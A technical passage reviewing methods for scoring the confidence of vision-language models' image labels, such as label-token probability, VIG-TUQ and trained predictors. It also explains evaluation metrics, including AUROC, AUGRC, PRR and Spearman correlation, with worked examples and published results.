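For Gemma-3, the label token worked about as well as the written number. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The label token reached 0.667 on the validation patches and 0.690 on the external ones, compared with 0.701 and 0.709 for the written number.

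The study's main measure is the accuracy of labels accepted without review in a simulated review queue, averaged as the share of patches sent to review rises from 0% to 99%. Sending patches to review in random order would score the model's overall accuracy. Ordering them by either of Gemma-3's confidence measures scored 10.6 to 13.3 percentage points higher. On patches where the top 20 tokens included all nine classes, the label token's confidence still beat random order by 4.6 points on the validation set and 6.0 on the external set.

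MedGemma's written confidence was nearly always the same number, and it did no better than a random order on the validation patches. The label token did 4.9 points better, so it looked like a success at first. The table gives results for the patches where the 20 tokens covered every class and for the external patches. All figures are percentage points of accepted accuracy.

| MedGemma's label token | Validation, against random order | Validation, against written number | External, against random order | External, against written number |
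|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | +4.9 | +5.7 | −5.6 | −7.7 |
| Patches with all nine classes in the top 20 | −6.4 | −7.6 | −9.9 | −11.2 |

The missing classes explain part of the reversal. When fewer classes appeared, the total in step 4 was smaller and the confidence tended to be higher. MedGemma also happened to be right more often on those patches. It was right on 45.1% of patches with seven classes, 39.5% with eight and 36.9% with nine. The number of classes found therefore tended to raise the confidence where the model was more often right, whatever probability it had given its label. This can't be the whole explanation, because the label token also beat the written number by 8.4 points among patches with exactly eight classes, where the count is constant.

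On the external patches, the cause was a difference between classes. MedGemma labelled 57.5% of them smooth muscle, with an average label-token confidence of 0.942, but only 13.0% of those labels were right. It was less confident about background and adipose tissue (0.805 and 0.840), where it was right 88% of the time. Ranking all the patches together by confidence therefore placed most of the errors among the most confident labels. Within the background and adipose labels, the same score separated right labels from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.880.

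This suggests taking the predicted class into account, for example by ranking each class separately. Sinhal and colleagues tried a simpler ranking on the full external set. It ignored confidence and used only how often MedGemma had been right about each predicted class on the validation patches. On average, 57.7% of the accepted labels were correct, compared with 38.9% when ranking by written confidence and 35.2% when ranking at random. Ranking by past accuracy requires checked labels for every class, and it ranks all patches with the same predicted label equally.

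MedGemma's external result is tentative. The patches come from only 25 slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. A correlation of about 0.1 between them would make both external reversals statistically uncertain. The label-token runs also used the early parser, which sometimes parsed "background" as "debris". This error changes both whether the label counts as correct and which class's probability is used as the confidence.

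### Weighting tokens by their dependence on the image

Counting one token is awkward when an answer contains several words that matter, such as "a red crab under a rock". Hoche and colleagues propose VIG-TUQ, which counts every token but gives more weight to those that depend on the image. They got the idea from running seven models on OK-VQA with and without the image. For all seven, removing the image changed the model's internal vectors more when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

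The method measures dependence on the image in two ways. The first removes the image, keeps the question and the answer so far, and recomputes the next-token distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much this distribution differs from the original. It is zero if the two are identical and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. The divergence should be near zero for "is" or "a" and large for "crab".

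The other measure uses attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier position contributes when the model computes the next token. Hoche and colleagues pick one layer, add up the attention to the visual tokens, and average over the layer's parallel attention units, called heads.

Dividing each measure by its total over the answer turns it into shares that sum to one. If D(t) is the token's share by the first measure, A(t) its share by the second and H(t) its entropy, the uncertainty of the answer is

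U = Σ [a · D(t) + b · A(t)] · H(t)

where the sum runs over the tokens and the constants a and b set how much each measure counts. The shares in this table are invented, while the entropies are those of the crab answer with one close rival.

| Token | Entropy | Share by removing the image | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| object | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| is | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
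| a | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| crab | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

The plain mean entropy is 0.25. Weighting by the first share raises it to 0.81, close to the entropy of "crab" alone, and weighting by attention raises it to 0.38. With a and b both set to 1, U is the sum of the two weighted values, 1.19.

If the answer is a single token, that token's share is always 1, so U is its entropy multiplied by a constant and ranks labels in the same order as plain entropy. Because the shares are relative, they can't show that the model ignored the image throughout the answer. A model that confidently calls a blue orange "orange" still gets a low uncertainty.

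The weighting helped somewhat on longer answers. Hoche and colleagues averaged the AUROC over seven models for each of four sets of questions about images.

| Score | OK-VQA (general knowledge) | VizWiz (photos by blind people) | VQA-RAD (radiology) | AdVQA (adversarial questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 |
| Weighted by removing the image | 0.628 | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.605 |
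| Weighted by attention | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| VIG-TUQ (both) | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 |

The largest gain is on VQA-RAD, from 0.642 to 0.684, but it is also the least certain because the test set has only 500 questions and the 95% intervals (±0.027) overlap. The gain on OK-VQA is smaller but more certain. Most of the improvement comes from attention. Removing the image, the more intuitive measure, did slightly worse than plain entropy on two of the four sets when used alone.

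The method needs some checked answers to choose a, b and the layer, although Hoche and colleagues call it training-free. In the cases they examined, 100 examples gave almost the same AUROC as 1,000. A single setting per model, shared by all four question sets, still improved on plain entropy by 0.011 to 0.039. Generating and scoring an answer took 1.37 seconds on average with their method, compared with 1.01 seconds with plain entropy.

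They also tested whether the weights pick out the right tokens. In one test, they split each answer into the half of its tokens that depended most on the image and the half that depended least, then scored each half by its unweighted mean entropy. The score from the half that depended more on the image separated right from wrong answers better, whichever of the two measures they used to split the tokens.

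Another test hid parts of the image from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and recomputed the mean token probability of its VQA-RAD answers. This score had an AUROC of 0.687 with the image intact, 0.629 with a random 10% of the visual tokens hidden, and 0.569 with the 10% that received the most attention hidden. So the parts of the image that receive the most attention do matter to the score. The test is weaker evidence about the weights VIG-TUQ puts on the words of the answer, and hiding parts of the image may also disturb the model in other ways.

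### Weighting tokens by meaning

Hoche and colleagues compared VIG-TUQ with two methods first developed for text. One of them, Token-SAR, gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning of the answer. It deletes one token at a time, and a separate language model rates how similar the shortened text is to the original on a scale from −1 to 1. The token's relevance is 1 minus the absolute value of this rating. In the crab answer, deleting "crab" changes the meaning much more than deleting "The". Token-SAR then divides each token's relevance by the total relevance and weights the token's negative log-probability by the result.

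Weighting tokens by relevance made the ranking worse, although it was a plausible remedy for dilution. Averaged over the seven models, adding the weights to the log-probability lowered its AUROC from 0.624 to 0.591 on OK-VQA, from 0.646 to 0.588 on VizWiz, from 0.639 to 0.616 on VQA-RAD and from 0.615 to 0.564 on AdVQA. Perhaps short answers contain too few filler words for the weights to help, and the similarity ratings mostly add noise.

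Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) keeps the weights unchanged but counts an alternative token as a sign of uncertainty only if it contradicts the token the model wrote. At each position, it uses a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another or contradicts it, to compare the most probable alternatives with the written token. The score is the probability of the alternatives that mean the same as the written token, divided by the probability of those that mean the same or contradict it. Alternatives that do neither are ignored.

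CCP deals with the synonym problem. In the earlier example, the model's probability was split between "laptop" and "notebook" for one photo and between "laptop" and "tablet" for another. If the inference model treats "notebook" as another word for "laptop", the first label scores at least 0.95 and the second 0.60, so CCP correctly ranks the first above the second.

CCP beat mean token entropy only on AdVQA, with an AUROC of 0.631 against 0.612. It scored lower on VizWiz and VQA-RAD and about the same on OK-VQA, and it took 3.35 seconds per answer. Someone who labels images with a fixed list of classes can get most of the benefit by replacing the inference model with a table that maps words to classes. Adding up the probabilities of all the words for one class then removes the competition between synonyms.

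### Learning the weights from checked answers

One can train a small network to predict from the token data whether an answer is right, instead of choosing the tokens or weights by hand. Petryk and colleagues did this for captions in 2023. They gave OFA the start of a reference caption, let it predict the next word, and counted the prediction as correct if any reference caption with the same start continued that way. After "a dog", the words "sleeping", "asleep" and "laying" might count as correct. "Resting" would count as wrong if no reference used it, so the training labels contain some errors.

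They then used the scores to choose among 25 candidate captions for each image, rejecting captions that mentioned an object with low confidence. Without this step, 2.79% of the captions from the largest OFA model mentioned an object that was not in the reference annotations. The plain token probability reduced this to 1.81%, and the trained network reduced it to 1.74%. The network helped more with the two smaller models, where the share was 2.47% and 9.87% with the plain probability and 2.05% and 8.79% with the network. For the largest model, nearly all of the benefit came from scoring only the words that name objects, and training the network on thousands of captioned images added little.

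*Diverging Towards Hallucination* (Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai, 2025) describes a more recent method, MTRE, which uses the logits for the whole vocabulary at each of the first ten positions, not just the probability of the written token. For each position, a small network uses these logits to estimate the probability p that the answer is reliable. MTRE adds up log(p / (1 − p)) over the positions and accepts the answer if the total is zero or more. Several values of p slightly below 0.5 can therefore outweigh one above it. The sum treats the positions as independent evidence, which they are not, but this keeps the calculation manageable.

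Compared with a simple linear classifier trained only on the first token's logits, MTRE raised the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.924 when four older models counted overlapping circles, and from 0.845 to 0.913 when they counted triangles. The gain was under 0.01 for intersecting lines, and there was none for answers to MathVista's math problems (0.714 and 0.713). The two methods were also about equal at recognising unsafe or deceptive questions, where the first token was already very informative. Later tokens seem to help when the error comes late in the answer. MTRE's better results may also come partly from its network, which is more flexible than a linear classifier. For a class name of one or two tokens, ten positions would mostly cover text the model writes after the label.

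HARMONY, from Mushtaq and colleagues, uses a network with 113 million parameters to predict whether an answer is correct. The network's inputs are the text of the question and answer, the probability of each answer token, and the vision-language model's hidden states, which are its internal vectors at each token. On LLaVA-13B's answers to A-OKVQA, whose questions require common sense as well as the image, HARMONY had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.775 for the length-normalised probability.

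Mushtaq and colleagues also trained the network on subsets of its inputs. It scored 0.595 with the text alone and 0.802 with the text and token probabilities, so learning how to combine the probabilities improved on the fixed formula by about 0.03. Adding the hidden states raised the score by another 0.035, because they carry information about the image that the probabilities lack.

The methods differ a great deal in what they require.

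| Method | Checked answers | Extra model | Data from the labelling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label token | None | None | Top alternatives at one position |
| VIG-TUQ | About 100, for its settings | None | Full distributions and attention weights |
| Token-SAR | None for training | Similarity model | Probabilities of the written tokens |
| CCP | None for training | Inference model | Top alternatives at every position |
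| MTRE | 200 to 750 in the tests | Small trained network | All logits for ten positions |
| HARMONY | At least 2,000 | Trained network of 113 million parameters | Token probabilities and hidden states |

Only the label token, Token-SAR and CCP can work with a commercial interface that returns log-probabilities. The trained methods also depend on the kind of question they were trained on. When Mushtaq and colleagues mixed questions from OK-VQA into the A-OKVQA test, the AUROC of every trained method and of the plain probability fell, though HARMONY stayed ahead. Training brings no benefit if the training set is small. With LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA, HARMONY needed about 2,000 checked answers to match the length-normalised probability and about 6,000 to beat the earlier trained methods.

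## Testing the score on labelled examples

Even a score that needs no training must be tested on some checked answers, because nothing else shows whether low scores go with wrong labels on a given set of images. A person takes a random sample of the images the model has labelled and labels them by hand. The model's label counts as right if it names the same class. One then compares the scores of the right labels with those of the wrong ones.

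The sample has to be random. Someone who checks only the lowest-scored labels misses the confident errors, which do the most damage in a review queue. It's also safer to hide the model's answer from the person checking. When Kisel and colleagues had people relabel part of ImageNet, the annotation tool showed the top 20 model predictions for each image. This kept annotators from overlooking classes, but the researchers concede it may have biased them.

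Using the same sample both to choose between several scores and to test the chosen one makes that score look better than it is, because part of its lead is luck. Choosing the score on one half of the sample and testing it on the other half avoids this.

### A small case

Suppose the sample has five labels. The three right ones score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and the two wrong ones score 0.85 and 0.60. The table gives the usual measures for this case.

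| Measure | What it measures | Value here | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often a right label outscores a wrong one | 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spearman correlation | How closely the order of the scores follows correctness | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0 |
| PRR | How much of a perfect ranking's gain the score achieves | 0.67 or 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| AUGRC | How many wrong labels slip through, averaged over all cut-offs | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
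| ECE | How far the scores are from the actual share of right labels | 0.20 | Does not depend on ranking | Does not depend on ranking |

AUROC is the easiest to work out by hand. Three right labels and two wrong ones make six pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label has the higher score in every pair except one, where it scores 0.70 and the wrong label scores 0.85. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

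### Ranking against calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the labels into bins by score. It takes the absolute difference between each bin's average score and its share of right labels, then averages these differences, weighted by the number of labels in each bin. The five labels have an average score of 0.80 and 60% are right, so the ECE with a single bin is 0.20. With ten bins of equal width it would be 0.38, because most of the occupied bins would hold one label, making their share of right labels either 0% or 100%. ECE values from small samples are therefore not very informative, and values computed with different bins are not comparable.

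Subtracting 0.20 from all five scores reduces the single-bin ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the order of the scores doesn't change. A model can thus be badly overconfident and still rank its errors well. A model can also be perfectly calibrated and fail to rank them. If it is right 60% of the time and gives every label a score of 0.60, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores can't separate right labels from wrong ones.

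In real models, a score's calibration can improve while its ability to separate wrong answers from correct ones gets worse. When Welch and colleagues had Gemma-3-4B reason before naming the breed of a cat or dog, the ECE of its sequence probability improved from 0.301 to 0.161, but its prediction rejection ratio worsened from 0.498 to 0.200. Someone who checked only the ECE would have thought the score had become more useful.

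ECE also requires scores between 0 and 1, but entropy and perplexity are not limited to that range. Hoche and colleagues rescaled all their scores to fit it before computing ECE, so their ECE values depend partly on the rescaling. A better way is to learn the conversion from checked answers. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) set aside a labelled sample, sort it into bins by score and use the average quality in each bin as the confidence for new answers with similar scores. All answers in a bin get the same confidence, so ranking them still requires the original score.

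The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a label's score and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It reflects both ranking and calibration, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists it separately from measures of either. The five labels have a Brier score of 0.237. Giving every label a score of 0.60 would be almost as good (0.240), and subtracting 0.20 from each original score would be clearly better (0.197).

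### Spearman correlation and its ceiling

Some papers report Spearman's rank correlation between the score and correctness. This is the correlation between correctness and the ranks of the scores, where the lowest score has rank 1. It can't normally reach 1, because the ranks take many values and correctness takes only two.

Converting from AUROC shows the limit. Let n be the number of labels and a the fraction that are correct, and suppose no two scores are equal.

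1. The average rank of the right labels exceeds that of the wrong ones by (n/2) × (2·AUROC − 1). In the small case, the right labels have ranks 5, 4 and 2 and the wrong ones 3 and 1, so the averages are 3.67 and 2. The difference of 1.67 is 2.5 × 0.67.
2. The correlation between the ranks and a right-or-wrong outcome is this difference times √(a(1 − a)), divided by the standard deviation of the ranks.
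3. The standard deviation of the ranks 1 to n is √((n² − 1)/12), which is close to n/√12 unless n is very small. The n then cancels.

This gives

Spearman = √(3a(1 − a)) × (2·AUROC − 1)

For the five labels the formula gives 0.57, while the exact value is 0.58. With a hundred labels the difference is negligible.

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, so the highest possible correlation is √(3a(1 − a)), where a is the labels' accuracy. This limit peaks at 0.866 when half the labels are right and falls as accuracy moves away from 50%.

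| Accuracy | Highest possible Spearman | AUROC when Spearman is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.38 | Impossible |

At 90% accuracy, a correlation of 0.4 is more than three quarters of what a perfect score could achieve, although it would often be considered moderate. The same correlation can also mean different things for models with different accuracy. In Welch and colleagues' results for pet breeds without reasoning, mean token entropy had a slightly higher correlation for Gemma-3-4B (0.404) than for Qwen3-VL-32B (0.392). But Gemma labelled 65.2% of the photos correctly and Qwen 82.2%. Converting the correlations gives an AUROC of about 0.74 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, so the score ranked Qwen's labels better.

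*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls Spearman numerically equivalent to AUROC when correctness takes discrete values. On one fixed set of answers, the two metrics do put competing scores in the same order if none of the scores has ties. But their values are not interchangeable, and they can order scores differently when the scores come from sets of answers with different accuracy.

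The ceiling does not apply when many scores are tied. For example, agreement among ten repeated answers can take only a few values. A score with two values that matched correctness exactly would have a correlation of 1.

### What a reviewer would gain

A risk-coverage curve shows how many errors remain after review, which AUROC and Spearman don't measure directly. Coverage is the share of labels accepted without review, and selective risk is the share of those accepted labels that are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk more generally as the expected loss on accepted cases divided by coverage, so that some errors can count more than others. Generalised risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of labels. For the five labels, accepting the highest scores first gives these values.

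| Labels accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Selective risk is the number to report for one chosen cut-off, because it shows how far users can trust the labels that nobody checked. The usual single number for comparing scores across all cut-offs is the area under the selective-risk curve (AURC).

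Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. A wrong label with the highest score adds to the risk at every coverage, and adds most when only a few labels have been accepted. In a sample of 1,000, a wrong label ranked first adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one ranked in the middle. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had a better AURC than another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its errors. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones were enough to make its AURC worse. Several of those confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong reference label.

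They propose the area under the generalised-risk curve (AUGRC), where the error in first place counts only twice as much as the one in the middle. It changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of their six datasets. For right-or-wrong outcomes it follows from AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For the five labels, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, which is the chance that, of two labels drawn at random, the first is wrong and has the higher score. The second term stays the same however the labels are ranked. A random score would give half the error rate, here 0.20. The formula can also be used to check published numbers. For mean token entropy on pet breeds with Qwen3-VL-8B, Welch and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.3%, a Spearman correlation of 0.431 and an AUGRC of 0.053. At that accuracy, the correlation and the AUGRC both convert to an AUROC of 0.81.

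Because AUGRC includes accuracy, it suits choosing a model and score to deploy together, but it can't isolate the quality of the score. A model with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of only 0.60 has an AUGRC of 0.041. One with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95 has a worse AUGRC, 0.056, although its errors are much easier to find. Amara, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Why Context Matters in VQA & Reasoning*, used AUGRC on 100 yes-or-no questions about images and concluded that the PaliGemma model was harmfully overconfident compared with LLaVA models. Their score was an entropy over ten sampled answers, but AUGRC can't show overconfidence with any score. It uses only the order of the scores, not their values, so halving the model's confidence throughout would not change it. A high AUGRC can come from low accuracy, poor ranking or both.

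The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) removes most of the effect of accuracy by comparing a score with a random ranking and a perfect one. Papers differ in which of two curves they use to compute it. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) uses a curve of the errors left in the whole set when a perfect reviewer corrects each rejected prediction. If predictions are rejected in random order, this curve falls in a straight line from the model's error rate to zero. PRR is the area between this line and the score's curve, divided by the area between the line and the curve of a perfect ranking. For right-or-wrong outcomes, this version of PRR equals 2·AUROC − 1, or 0.67 for the five labels, so reporting it beside AUROC adds no information.

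*How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) tests programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning. Its version of PRR drops the rejected predictions and averages the quality of the rest, which gives the five labels a PRR of 0.75. Welch and colleagues seem to use this version too, since they report 0.735 for Qwen3-VL-8B's entropy on pet breeds, where the other version would give about 0.61. Values from the two versions are not comparable. The second version is a rescaled AURC, so it has the same weakness for confident errors. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* mentions reports of distorted results when the curve runs past 50% rejection. This is plausible because few predictions remain there. In both versions, a negative PRR means that the score tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive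 Structured Prediction* (2020) calls such estimates "perverse".

For a labelling project, AUROC and the risk-coverage curve are usually enough. AUROC measures how well the uncertainty score ranks wrong labels above correct ones, and the curve shows the error rate among the labels that remain as the most uncertain ones are removed.

### Too few errors or too few sources

The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, which for a good labeller is the wrong labels. Testing the score of a more accurate model therefore requires more checked labels. With 200 checked labels, half of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about ±0.07 by a standard approximation. If only 20 are wrong, the interval is roughly ±0.1, which includes both mediocre and very good scores. Checking 1,000 labels at the same 10% error rate narrows it to about ±0.05.

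Bootstrapping gives an interval for the AUROC without a formula. One draws a new sample of the same size from the checked labels, with replacement, computes the AUROC, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. To compare two scores, one computes the difference between their AUROCs on each resample. Comparing their separate intervals would overstate the uncertainty about which is better, because both scores are tested on the same easy and hard images.

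Images often come in groups, such as frames from one video or patches from one slide, and a group contains less information than the same number of unrelated images. With a correlation of 0.1 between patches from the same slide, the 2,000 external patches in Sinhal and colleagues' label-token test would be only as informative as about 225 independent patches for estimating accuracy, assuming an equal number from each of the 25 slides. Resampling whole slides or videos when bootstrapping accounts for this correlation, and checking a few images from each of many sources reduces its effect.

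### Errors in judging correctness

Checking by hand is slow, so researchers often have a program or another language model decide whether an answer matches the reference. Hoche and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B for this. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show how the judge's mistakes affect the measured AUROC. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the score, their result simplifies to

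measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

where p is the share of answers marked right that really are right, and q is the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 and the judge is strict, so that p is 0.95 but q is only 0.80. The measured AUROC is then 0.725. Random mistakes make every score look weaker than it is, but on average they leave the order of the scores intact, as long as p and q add up to more than 1.

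Grading mistakes are worse when they depend on the same thing as the score, because they can favour one score over another. A right answer in unusual words tends to have a low token probability, and a judge that looks for matching words may mark it wrong. The low probability then counts as detecting an error, even though the answer was right. For image labels, a table of synonyms prevents most such mistakes.

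Santilli and colleagues found this effect with answer length. They tested eight uncertainty scores on text-only questions with four models, four datasets and seven ways of judging correctness. Some measures of word overlap give longer answers lower scores, as sequence probability does. Under several of these measures, answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty scores. When language models judged the answers, length ranked last. The language-model judges also agreed best with human labels on 450 of the answers, each labelled by four people.

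Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges, but only after checking them against human labels on the task at hand. It is also best not to have the labelling model judge its own answers, since it may repeat the same mistakes with the same confidence. Ratings on a scale need particular care, as the judge that Amara and colleagues used to rate explanations from 0 to 10 tended to give 8.

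Wrong reference labels usually have the opposite effect and make a good score look worse. If the label at 0.85 in the small case was right and its reference was wrong, every right label would score above the one remaining wrong label, and the AUROC would be 1 instead of 0.83. One bad reference can change the AUROC this much when the sample contains few errors. Kisel and colleagues' relabelling raised the measured accuracy of PaliGemma 2 by 10.8 percentage points and that of GPT-4o by 6.0, so a large share of these models' apparent errors on ImageNet were not errors.

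Rechecking the model's most confident errors can reveal wrong labels. In a second round, Kisel and colleagues' annotators reviewed images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, and in about half of the disputed single-label cases they adopted its answer or added it to their own. But rechecking only the disagreements can only change answers from wrong to right, so it makes both the model and the score look better than they are. A fair recheck also includes some of the agreements, without telling the annotator which are which.

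The test also needs a rule for images that fit none of the classes. They made up 4.3% of the relabelled ImageNet images, and Kisel and colleagues counted any prediction on them as correct. This is reasonable for comparing accuracies, but in a test of a score it would count answers that are probably doubtful as correct. Qwen3-VL named a class outside the list on 24.2% of these images, compared with 10.5% overall. It is cleaner to leave these images out of the AUROC and report their number separately.

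### Easy and hard classes together

A score can have a good AUROC over all classes combined even if it can't find errors within any single class. Suppose a model labels 100 photos "dog", all with a score of 0.95, and 95 of these labels are right. It labels another 100 "wolf", all with a score of 0.70, and 55 are right. Within each class the AUROC is 0.5, because all the scores are the same. Over all 200 labels it is 0.77, because most of the right labels are "dog" and most of the wrong ones are "wolf".

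Reviewing the wolves first would still help, but the predicted class alone would give the same order without token probabilities. It is therefore worth computing the AUROC separately for each predicted class that has enough errors, and comparing the pooled ranking with one based only on each class's past accuracy. The pooled ranking can also be poor even though the score works well within some classes, as happened with MedGemma's tissue labels. The same comparison is useful when a sample mixes image sources or question types, because a score that only separates clear studio photos from blurred phone pictures will also look good over the whole set.

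## How well averaged scores have tracked correct answers

When a model answers without writing out any reasoning first, averaged token scores usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but often not by much. Most AUROCs lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The tests mostly use benchmark questions about images, and only a few resemble a labelling job.

### Seven models on open questions

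The lower figures come from Hoche and colleagues, who included the plain scores as baselines when they tested VIG-TUQ. The table shows the AUROC averaged over their seven models. Max-Prob is their name for a score based on the probabilities of the written tokens. The methods in the last two rows sample several answers to each question.

| Score | OK-VQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA | Seconds per answer |
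|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 1.01 |
| Max-Prob | 0.621 | 0.641 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 1.02 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.664 | 0.649 | 0.652 | 0.632 | 4.69 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.690 | 0.682 | 0.656 | 0.646 | 5.68 |

Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Kernel language entropy also accounts for how similar the answers are to one another.

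Results for individual models were fairly close to these averages. Mean token entropy scored between 0.556 (Qwen3.5-2B on AdVQA) and 0.696 (IDEFICS-9B on VQA-RAD) across the 28 combinations of model and question set.

The margins of error are probably wider than they look. The paper gives ±0.008 for OK-VQA, ±0.012 for VizWiz, ±0.027 for VQA-RAD and ±0.015 for AdVQA. One table caption labels these as 95% confidence intervals, but the text describes them as standard deviations. Their size fits a standard deviation, which should be about 0.025 for 500 answers and an AUROC of 0.64. A 95% interval for one model on VQA-RAD is then about ±0.05. All 28 results are still above chance, but most differences between methods on VQA-RAD are too small to distinguish from noise.

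### Four newer models

Welch and colleagues got better results with newer models. These are their figures for mean token entropy with Qwen3-VL-8B. They don't report AUROC, so the last column shows AUROC values converted from their Spearman correlations with the formula given earlier.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Spearman | PRR | AUROC (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3% | 0.431 | 0.735 | 0.81 |
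| OK-VQA | 55.9% | 0.392 | 0.510 | 0.73 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% | 0.331 | 0.479 | 0.70 |
| MathVista | 63.6% | 0.262 | 0.413 | 0.66 |

The conversion assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that no two scores are equal. Converting the reported AUGRC as well provides a check. For all four models in the study, the two conversions agree to within 0.003 on pet breeds, MMMU-Pro-Vision and MathVista. On OK-VQA, the AUGRC conversion gives values up to 0.02 lower. The usual scoring for OK-VQA gives partial credit to an answer that only one or two annotators wrote, which would explain the mismatch. The OK-VQA figure of 0.73 could therefore be nearer 0.71.

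The same conversion for the other three models gives a wider range.

| Model | Pet breeds | OK-VQA | MMMU-Pro-Vision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Naming a pet's breed is the closest of these tasks to ordinary image labelling, and it is the only one where all four models reach 0.74 or more. On the other benchmarks the result depends heavily on the model, so a figure published for one model is a poor guide to another, even on the same images. InternVL3-9B and Qwen3-VL-8B answer nearly the same share of MathVista questions correctly (63.7% and 63.6%), but entropy separates right from wrong answers far better for InternVL. Gemma-3-4B gets only 19% of the MMMU-Pro-Vision questions right, and its entropy is almost no help in identifying which ones.

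### Why the two studies disagree

On OK-VQA, which both studies used, mean token entropy scored 0.60 to 0.65 for the seven models tested by Hoche and colleagues and about 0.63 to 0.76 for the four tested by Welch and colleagues. The choice of questions therefore can't fully explain the difference between the studies' results. Several other things differed between the studies at once.

The two studies probably scored answers of different lengths. Welch and colleagues asked the models for one or two words between tags and scored only the text inside the tags, which was about two tokens long on OK-VQA. Hoche and colleagues averaged over the whole answer, and their AUROC rose when they gave more weight to the tokens that depended on the image. That could happen only if many answers contained several tokens, some of them uninformative.

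Grading errors are another possible cause of the gap. Hoche and colleagues used a language model to mark the answers, and random mistakes in its marking would have lowered their AUROCs. To reduce a true AUROC of 0.73 to 0.627, the model would have to mark about 22% of answers incorrectly, assuming it was equally likely to mark a correct answer wrong as a wrong answer correct. A more believable error rate would explain only part of the gap.

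The decoding method may matter too. Welch and colleagues sampled answers at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. When a model gives two labels similar probabilities, sampling often picks the less likely one, which adds errors where entropy is already high. This lowers the model's accuracy but makes the score appear better at detecting errors. If Hoche and colleagues decoded greedily throughout, as they did in their pilot study, their models would have made fewer of these easily detected errors.

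LLaVA-1.5 and the first IDEFICS, both from 2023, are only weak evidence that newer models do better, because Qwen3.5-2B, the newest model in the study by Hoche and colleagues, has the lowest average over the four question sets (0.616). Size doesn't explain the differences any better, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B beat the 7B version on all four.

A fixed list of answers might also help, because it removes most competition between synonyms. The standard prompt used by Welch and colleagues lists the permitted options, and results on pet breeds were good. However, MMMU-Pro-Vision is also multiple choice, and its results were worse than those on OK-VQA for three of the four models. Measuring how much each factor contributes would require an experiment that changes one at a time. Someone who asks for a bare class name from a short list can reasonably hope for results closer to those on pet breeds, but should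 test this.

### Probability or entropy

Neither mean token entropy nor Max-Prob was consistently better in the tests by Hoche and colleagues. Entropy scored higher in 19 of the 28 combinations, lower in eight and the same in one. Averaged over the models, entropy led by 0.006 to 0.016 on three question sets and trailed by 0.009 on AdVQA. The largest single difference favoured Max-Prob, which scored 0.665 to entropy's 0.594 on AdVQA with IDEFICS-9B. Entropy and the mean log-probability differed by no more than 0.012 in any of the 28 combinations.

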